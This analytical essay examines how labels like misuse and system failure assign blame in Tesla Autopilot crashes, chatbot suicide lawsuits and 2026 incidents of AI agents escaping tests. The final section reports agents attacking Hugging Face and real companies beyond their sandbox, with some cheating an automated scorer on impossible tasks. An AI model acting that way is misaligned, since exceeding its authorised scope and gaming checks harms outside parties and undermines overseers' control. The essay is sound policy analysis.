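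### The 94% statistic

In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published Santokh Singh's summary of a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. Researchers investigated 5,470 crashes, a sample that represented about 2.2 million, and assigned each a "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, which was often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2% each. For years, people who blamed drivers could cite the 94% as an official figure, although Singh had warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

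Officials often left the warning out. In NHTSA's 2017 guidance on automated driving, Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, used the 94% figure to argue that automation could save many lives. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, called on the transportation department to stop using the figure. She objected that it relieved everyone but drivers of responsibility for safety, including carmakers and road designers.

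Her objection is sound, because a survey that records one late failure per crash will mostly find drivers at fault. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction, the survey records the driver's error as the critical reason, even if a street lamp would have prevented the crash. Li and colleagues' count of generative AI incidents has the same weakness. The crash statistic is an especially poor guide to systems like Autopilot, because they still rely on a human to catch the software's mistakes, and driver error can be used both to justify buying them and to excuse their crashes.

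### Tesla's case

According to Insurance Journal (2024), Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and needs a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. On this account, a driver who ignores the instructions is responsible for the result. Tesla also argues that customers are safer if they can decide for themselves when to use the system. It reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, compared with one for every 1.4 million miles without it.

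Some of the difference between those figures comes from the roads, because people use Autopilot largely on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. The figures alone therefore don't show that restricting Autopilot would lead to more deaths. They also cover only a minority of crashes. Tesla generally counts those in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes reported to American police in 2021.

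Some crashes fit Tesla's account well. In one, a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Better monitoring of the driver's attention probably would not have helped much.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

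NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

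| Type of crash | Number | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Loss of traction | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off Autosteer but not cruise control, and the car left its lane |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds. In a larger group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

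These figures seem to support Tesla, since anyone who fails to notice an obstacle for ten seconds isn't supervising the car. NHTSA drew a different conclusion because the drivers were meeting Tesla's own requirements for attention when they crashed. The car's checks had classified them as engaged when they weren't.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and Autosteer switched off if they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Competitors also tended to use names with words like "assist", while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on attention with a system that drivers could use very freely, and concluded that this led to "foreseeable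 misuse and avoidable crashes".

Comparing crash rates would have been a better test than comparing designs. Every brand has some careless customers, so a much higher rate among Teslas would have suggested that the car was partly to blame. But NHTSA could not rely on a simple comparison, because Teslas report many serious crashes automatically, while most other companies wait for customers to file claims. NHTSA's evidence is good support for the view that the design contributed, but it does not show how many of the 467 crashes a better design would have prevented.

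Of Hoffmann's six mechanisms, "failure of human oversight" fits these crashes better than misuse, which is limited to malicious acts. It also has the advantage of implicating both the designer and the person supervising.

### The recall and its five changes

After nearly two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, almost every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. It agreed "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and conceded only that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. The recall form has a space for the cause of the defect, which Tesla left as "not reported", so the recall could go ahead without the two sides agreeing on a cause.

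The remedy was a free over-the-air software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the update's five parts and several doubts about them.

| Problem | Change | Limit or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | Optional setting that switches off cruise control too | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers could reverse it, even while moving |
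| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Did not confine Autopilot to highways |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they switched it on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera | Acts only after repeated failures |
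| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, and the simplest remedy for its use elsewhere would have been to make it unavailable on other roads. The update in the second row instead monitored drivers more closely and suspended Autosteer for those who repeatedly failed the checks. Tesla had to provide the remedy, but most of it worked by getting drivers to follow instructions Tesla had already given them.

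NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026. Tesla did not state the cost, but updating software remotely is normally far cheaper than bringing two million cars into workshops.

It is less clear whether the recall worked. On the day NHTSA closed its first inquiry, it opened another into the recall, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars, covering all three types, though none involved a reported injury. Those 20 crashes in the first four and a half months were a lower rate than the 216 crashes of those types, or about 18 a month, that NHTSA had counted in the year to August 2023. The lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because cars received the update gradually and reports arrive late. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera,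 they could not detect any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so outsiders cannot make it. NHTSA does not seem to have announced a result.

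### The same diagnosis without the power to act

The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion six years before the recall. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was not intended for roads with junctions, such as this one. In its 2017 report, the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also said that Tesla's design had contributed by letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that conflicted with the company's guidance. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

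The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Tesla did not adopt that restriction. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. This time the NTSB also criticised NHTSA for failing to make sure that manufacturers had adequate safeguards.

NHTSA could require a recall, but it had investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect, emphasising that drivers had to pay full attention. The NTSB considered the design partly responsible that year but could not order a remedy. The recall came only after NHTSA had reached the same view of the design.

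This is fairly good evidence that the causal category mattered, because NHTSA had much the same legal powers in both inquiries. Classifying driver inattention as foreseeable misuse shifted responsibility for the remedy from the driver to the manufacturer. But NHTSA also had far more evidence by 2023, including hundreds of crashes that a 2021 order had required companies to report. With only a few crashes to examine, it might have closed the second case as it did the first. The NTSB's experience also suggests that the category would have changed little without a regulator able to compel a remedy.

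### The Benavides verdict

A court can also make a manufacturer pay, but only after someone has been hurt. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked beside the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

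McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so this crash also fits Tesla's account in part. He testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- a geographic limit that would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

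Under Florida's law on defective products, careless use alone does not clear the manufacturer, because the tests for a defect take foreseeability into account. One test is whether a product is as safe as ordinary consumers would expect when they use it as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks.

Tesla's supporters reply that the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that the missing features were not standard at the time and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for hazards that aren't there, and that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage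 it from offering any.

Phantom braking is a real objection to the third feature, but the other two are harder to dismiss as hindsight. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver, although few cars had it. It is unclear whether either feature would have stopped McGee, since he was pressing the accelerator himself.

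In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set total compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share.

| | Total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate and family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

Each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to Tesla rather than McGee added about $1.3 million to Tesla's share of the damages. Here, a judgement about cause determined who paid far more directly than in any of the grant programmes or guidelines. Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. A company found liable for this crash under such a rule would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover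 some of it from the driver.

Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes, and they did not depend on its 33% share of the fault. Florida reserves them for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury must have found that Tesla did something worse than sell a defective car. Hoffmann notes that intent is a spectrum that includes reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. A taxonomy with only "intentional" and "unintentional" categories has no good place for the jury's finding.

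Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

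Tesla's argument against the punitive award is probably stronger than its argument against liability. In 2025 a Florida appeals court barred the family of the driver who died in Delray Beach from seeking punitive damages, partly because Autopilot complied with industry standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the Benavides appeal as pending. The outcome matters beyond this case because dozens of similar lawsuits are under way.

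### Newer inquiries into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's more recent inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that can also drive on city streets but still requires supervision. One covers about 3.2 million vehicles and began with crashes in sun glare, fog and similar conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA asks about the possibility that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn drivers in time. The inquiry is now an engineering analysis, the stage that preceded the Autopilot recall. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

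The other inquiry, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* quotes NHTSA as saying that FSD "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". These violations are closer to system failure than to beyond-scope use, because if a car runs a red light on a street where its maker says it can drive, the software made the first mistake, though the driver may also be at fault for not stopping the car.

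Outsiders often cannot tell whether driver error or a design fault caused a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports on crashes listed in federal filings. The records are redacted, so it is difficult for the public to judge how much the driver, the road or the software contributed.

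## Misuse as a defence in chatbot lawsuits

Tesla blamed drivers who ignored its instructions, and also changed its software. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has responded similarly to lawsuits over users who died or came to harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case, it argued that a 16-year-old's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death. This is misuse in the loose sense, since nobody suggests that he wanted to hurt anyone else. The choice of label has no financial effect in a research paper, but in this case it could reduce what OpenAI owes the family or defeat their product claims.

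### The Raine family's claims and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his life and his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

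Besides objecting to individual replies, the family alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking by having it remember earlier conversations, imitate empathy and tend to agree with the user. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one for a defective design and one for failing to warn users. The family bases two more on the same accusations but brings them as negligence claims, which require showing that OpenAI was careless. The other three concern unfair business practices, the parents' own loss, and the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

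In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to his years of suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, by the family's count. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between, so both counts could be right, and a jury would need to read the replies.

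In its answer, OpenAI also attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its terms require a parent's permission for users under 18. The company also argued that he had got around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

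OpenAI's list combines several causal categories. "Unauthorised use" refers to the company's rules, "unintended use" is close to beyond-scope use, and "unforeseeable use" addresses a legal test. Defendants usually plead every defence they might need, because a judge may not let them add one later. The wording is therefore good evidence of which defences OpenAI's lawyers wanted to keep available, but weak evidence of what its engineers thought had gone wrong.

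### When misuse defeats a claim

A design defect is a fault in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. California courts use two tests for such defects. Under the first, which Florida also applies, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither test requires proof of carelessness, which is why lawyers call the liability "strict".

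Misuse is a complete defence to such a claim only in extreme cases. California's standard jury instructions require the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse, but a chair maker has to expect it and build the chair accordingly.

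OpenAI's own rules weaken this defence, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. The alleged 200 flags would be stronger evidence, since they would show that OpenAI's software detected what was happening at the time. The company's best reply is probably that it foresaw people in crisis using ChatGPT and built safeguards for them, but could not foresee how this user would evade those safeguards. However, developers employ people to find ways around their safeguards before each release, so they have reason to expect that a teenager might find one too.

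Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages a company owes. California juries can assign part of the fault to the injured person, even in a strict liability case. If a jury put a family's losses at $10 million and found the user 30% at fault, the company would owe $7 million. The Benavides jury similarly divided fault between Tesla and a driver, though the driver was not the person suing. In Adam's case, jurors would have to judge his conduct by the standard of a reasonable 16-year-old, and many would be reluctant to assign him much fault.

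Breach of the terms of use is a weaker argument on its own. In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract, and terms bind only people who have accepted them. The child in the clinic overdose case never accepted the terms, and the ban on medical dosing would tend to show that the developer had foreseen the nurse's request.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies from using the opposite defence, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In Stone's terms, companies can no longer tell an accidental story in which the machine acted and nobody is responsible. The law still lets them argue about foreseeability and other people's fault, so they can plead misuse.

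### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Strict liability generally does not apply to services, so a family suing over a service would have to prove negligence.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the US constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product where the claims arose from its defects rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

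That distinction works well for some features, such as a missing age check, which is part of the app whatever the characters say. The distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree, which developers produce through training but users encounter only as words. The Raines' case depends heavily on that sort of feature.

The ruling also has limited authority. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a Florida trial court's decision does not bind judges in California. Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury considered the design and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

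The California courts have not yet settled the matter. In February 2026 the San Francisco court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and Focal News described this as still a central question. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims would probably fail, and the causal dispute would shift from the design's effects to how carefully OpenAI behaved.

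In other cases, the person killed took no part in the conversation. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a parallel state case would not have resolved all the claims, so the decision was procedural. Nobody could accuse the mother of misusing ChatGPT, and any fault would have to be divided between her son and OpenAI.

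A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes closest to misuse in the strict sense, because the gunman intended to hurt people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This defence is more plausible than the one in Raine if his messages did not reveal his intent. It depends on what OpenAI knew, which matters more to the outcome than whether he broke its rules.

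### The attorneys general

State governments have brought a different kind of case. Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit against OpenAI. They coordinated the filings and used the same outside lawyers.

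| Case | Cause named | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Design choices that encouraged dependence; missing warnings | Damages; age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm |
| Garcia | Defects in the app's design; missing warnings | Damages; court orders restricting the app |
| Florida | A defective product, ignored safety warnings and deceptive business practices | Damages; changes to how ChatGPT treats young users |
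| Eight states | False claims of safety; a public nuisance that endangers residents' health | Changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages, deletion of data, and limits on developing AI models that can improve themselves |

The October suits mainly allege deception. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about a harmful product. The states cite the product's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also complain of flattering replies, unlawful collection of children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. California's separate suit concerns only the 2026 break-in by AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, describes the remedies,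 which reach well beyond children's use of chatbots.

Misuse is a weak defence against a claim of deception. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and it was not, the statement was false no matter what any one teenager typed. The states also argue that the harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), but their main claim does not depend on foreseeability. OpenAI could still cite its terms and warnings as evidence that it disclosed the risks.

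The states could allege deception without a theory of AI harm, because consumer protection laws let attorneys general punish misleading statements. The same laws had recently worked against social media companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures for children, which resolved claims by nearly every state. Families can get compensation for a defective product, so their lawyers blame the design, and a defendant can reduce that compensation by proving misuse. Each party names the cause that supports its claim or defence, as Kingdon's account of available solutions would predict. This suggests that a complaint is a better guide to the law than to how a harm came about.

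Politics may have influenced who sued. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although an earlier letter on chatbots and children had support from both parties. Including Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider much the same allegations and could reach different conclusions.

### What the companies changed, and when

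OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products several times while these cases were under way.

| Date | Change | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a crisis-line notice and stricter settings for minors | Garcia files her suit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Families in Texas file another suit |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks | Press reports of users' delusions and dependence |
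| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for parental controls and better responses in a crisis | The Raines file their suit |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with alerts about signs of distress | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing earlier that month |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress | California passes its law on companion chatbots |
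| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | A Senate bill would ban AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to apply protections for teenagers | California's law takes effect |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Meta settles with the states |

Most of these changes altered the product, though parental controls are a partial exception because they depend on parents setting them up. The company therefore does not seem to have been guided by the label "misuse". A company guided by that label would be more likely to enforce its terms of use, for instance by closing the accounts of people who discuss self-harm, which would be a cruel way to treat someone in a crisis.

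The changes resemble what the Raines asked the court to order. Without a court order, OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the family sued and began estimating users' ages within five months. It seems to have been slower to end dangerous conversations automatically. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. No court has tested this allegation. In October 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

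Litigation is the most obvious explanation for the timing, but its effect is hard to separate from that of press coverage. The *New York Times* published a long account of Adam's death on the day his parents sued, and OpenAI published its plans the same day. Journalists also drew much of their material from the lawsuit. The break reminders came three weeks before the suit, so the suit cannot explain them.

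Regulators were also pressing chatbot companies at the time. On 25 August 2025, a day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Meta and other companies (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). The letter dealt mainly with sexual conversations with children, but it also cited allegations that chatbots had steered one teenager towards suicide and suggested that another kill his parents. The letter could help explain OpenAI's parental controls and its better responses to users in a crisis, although OpenAI published its plans for them only a day later. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Bloomberg Law reports that some chatbot companies have changed their practices to prepare for possible investigations.

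California's law, SB 243, probably explains less of the companies' safety measures than its subject suggests. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for violations. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched parental controls, although companies could have anticipated the bill for months. The law does not require companies to exclude minors, as Character.AI did from its open-ended chats. Its special protections cover only users the operator knows to be minors, which gives operators little reason to find out which users are minors. One advantage of the law over a lawsuit is that operators must have a crisis procedure without anyone first deciding whether the user or the design is to blame.

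OpenAI's account in August 2025 was closer to system failure than to misuse. In a post published on the day of the Raine suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Three months later, in its answer to the suit, it pleaded misuse. The two positions are compatible because the post was about preventing future harm and the answer was about liability for a death that had already happened. A company can believe that a user was partly at fault and still decide that changing the product is the best way to protect future users.

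California courts do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, since that would discourage companies from making improvements. But in 1974 the state's Supreme Court decided that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines may be able to show a jury the parental controls OpenAI later launched as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI took that risk, presumably because leaving ChatGPT unchanged could have led to more deaths, more lawsuits and worse publicity.

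## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the chatbot lawsuits, OpenAI could argue that a user had contributed to the harm, but this time there was no user to blame. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four smaller break-ins by its own models. No outsider had misused either company's models and no customer had deployed them, so if the category "system failure" can be used to identify a responsible party and a remedy, it should work in these cases.

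### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. It ran them with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

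In each of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model was working alone. The models had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they got into the systems of real organisations. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

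Anthropic found three of the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. It did the review only because OpenAI had reported its own case. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August, after the first search had missed some records. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had not searched its own files, an incident database that relies on press reports would have missed all four.

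### Competing accounts of the cause

Anthropic changed its account of the incidents as it learned more. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet was part of a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' conduct. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic described two forms of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, where a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing, and recklessness, where it persisted with a task even when this could cause harm. The company also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote.

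Its experiments support the change. The researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped on its own during the real incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns.

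Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. It was not sufficient, since a more cautious model could have noticed the open connection and stopped. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test where the model was deliberately given internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that case.

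Wijk and colleagues point to the tasks as a further cause. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the exercise, but they joined because it might help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly took part.

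The evidence for these motives is largely the agents' own reasoning, and the same kind of evidence misled Anthropic in July. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine its planned remedies. METR has since called for deeper inquiries. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

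OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The phrase describes what the event might foretell but doesn't identify its cause. In a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. It asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

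California sued OpenAI in November. The state's Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. According to the state, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

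The table compares these accounts. The remedies it lists for the impossible tasks and the warning shot are partly inferred, because neither source presents its label as a full diagnosis.

| Cause or label | Who used it | Who is responsible | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic | Whoever built and checked the test environment | Verified isolation before each test |
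| Misaligned conduct | Anthropic | The developer that trained the model | Better training, and tests for recklessness |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | Wijk and colleagues | The developer that set the tasks and trained the agents | Solvable tasks, and training that does not reward cheating |
| Warning shot | OpenAI | OpenAI first, then the wider industry | Stronger standards for everyone |
| Foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards | Attorney General of California | OpenAI and its management | Court-ordered safeguards and civil penalties |

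Every row traces the cause to the developer, largely because OpenAI built, deployed and instructed the agents. The first row lists both Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models were using. The main dispute is therefore about how much blame the developer deserves and who else should pay for protection. OpenAI wants developers, deployers and users all to have duties. California argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

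Interests do not explain all of these labels. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep its July explanation of misconfiguration, which is an embarrassing but fixable mistake, while a misaligned model raises doubts about the product. It still changed its explanation to misalignment. That label does suit Anthropic's policy position, since the company cites the difficulty of testing for misalignment as a reason to coordinate the pace of AI development, but the experiments explain the change better.

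### A poor fit for the taxonomies

Misuse fits these incidents only in part. People did instruct the models to carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards deliberately reduced, but those people were the developer's own staff or contractors, and the intended targets were fictional. Beyond-scope use fits better, since the agents went well outside the exercise. But no person took them outside it, and CERRE found that the EU's rule on changed purposes has a gap for such cases.

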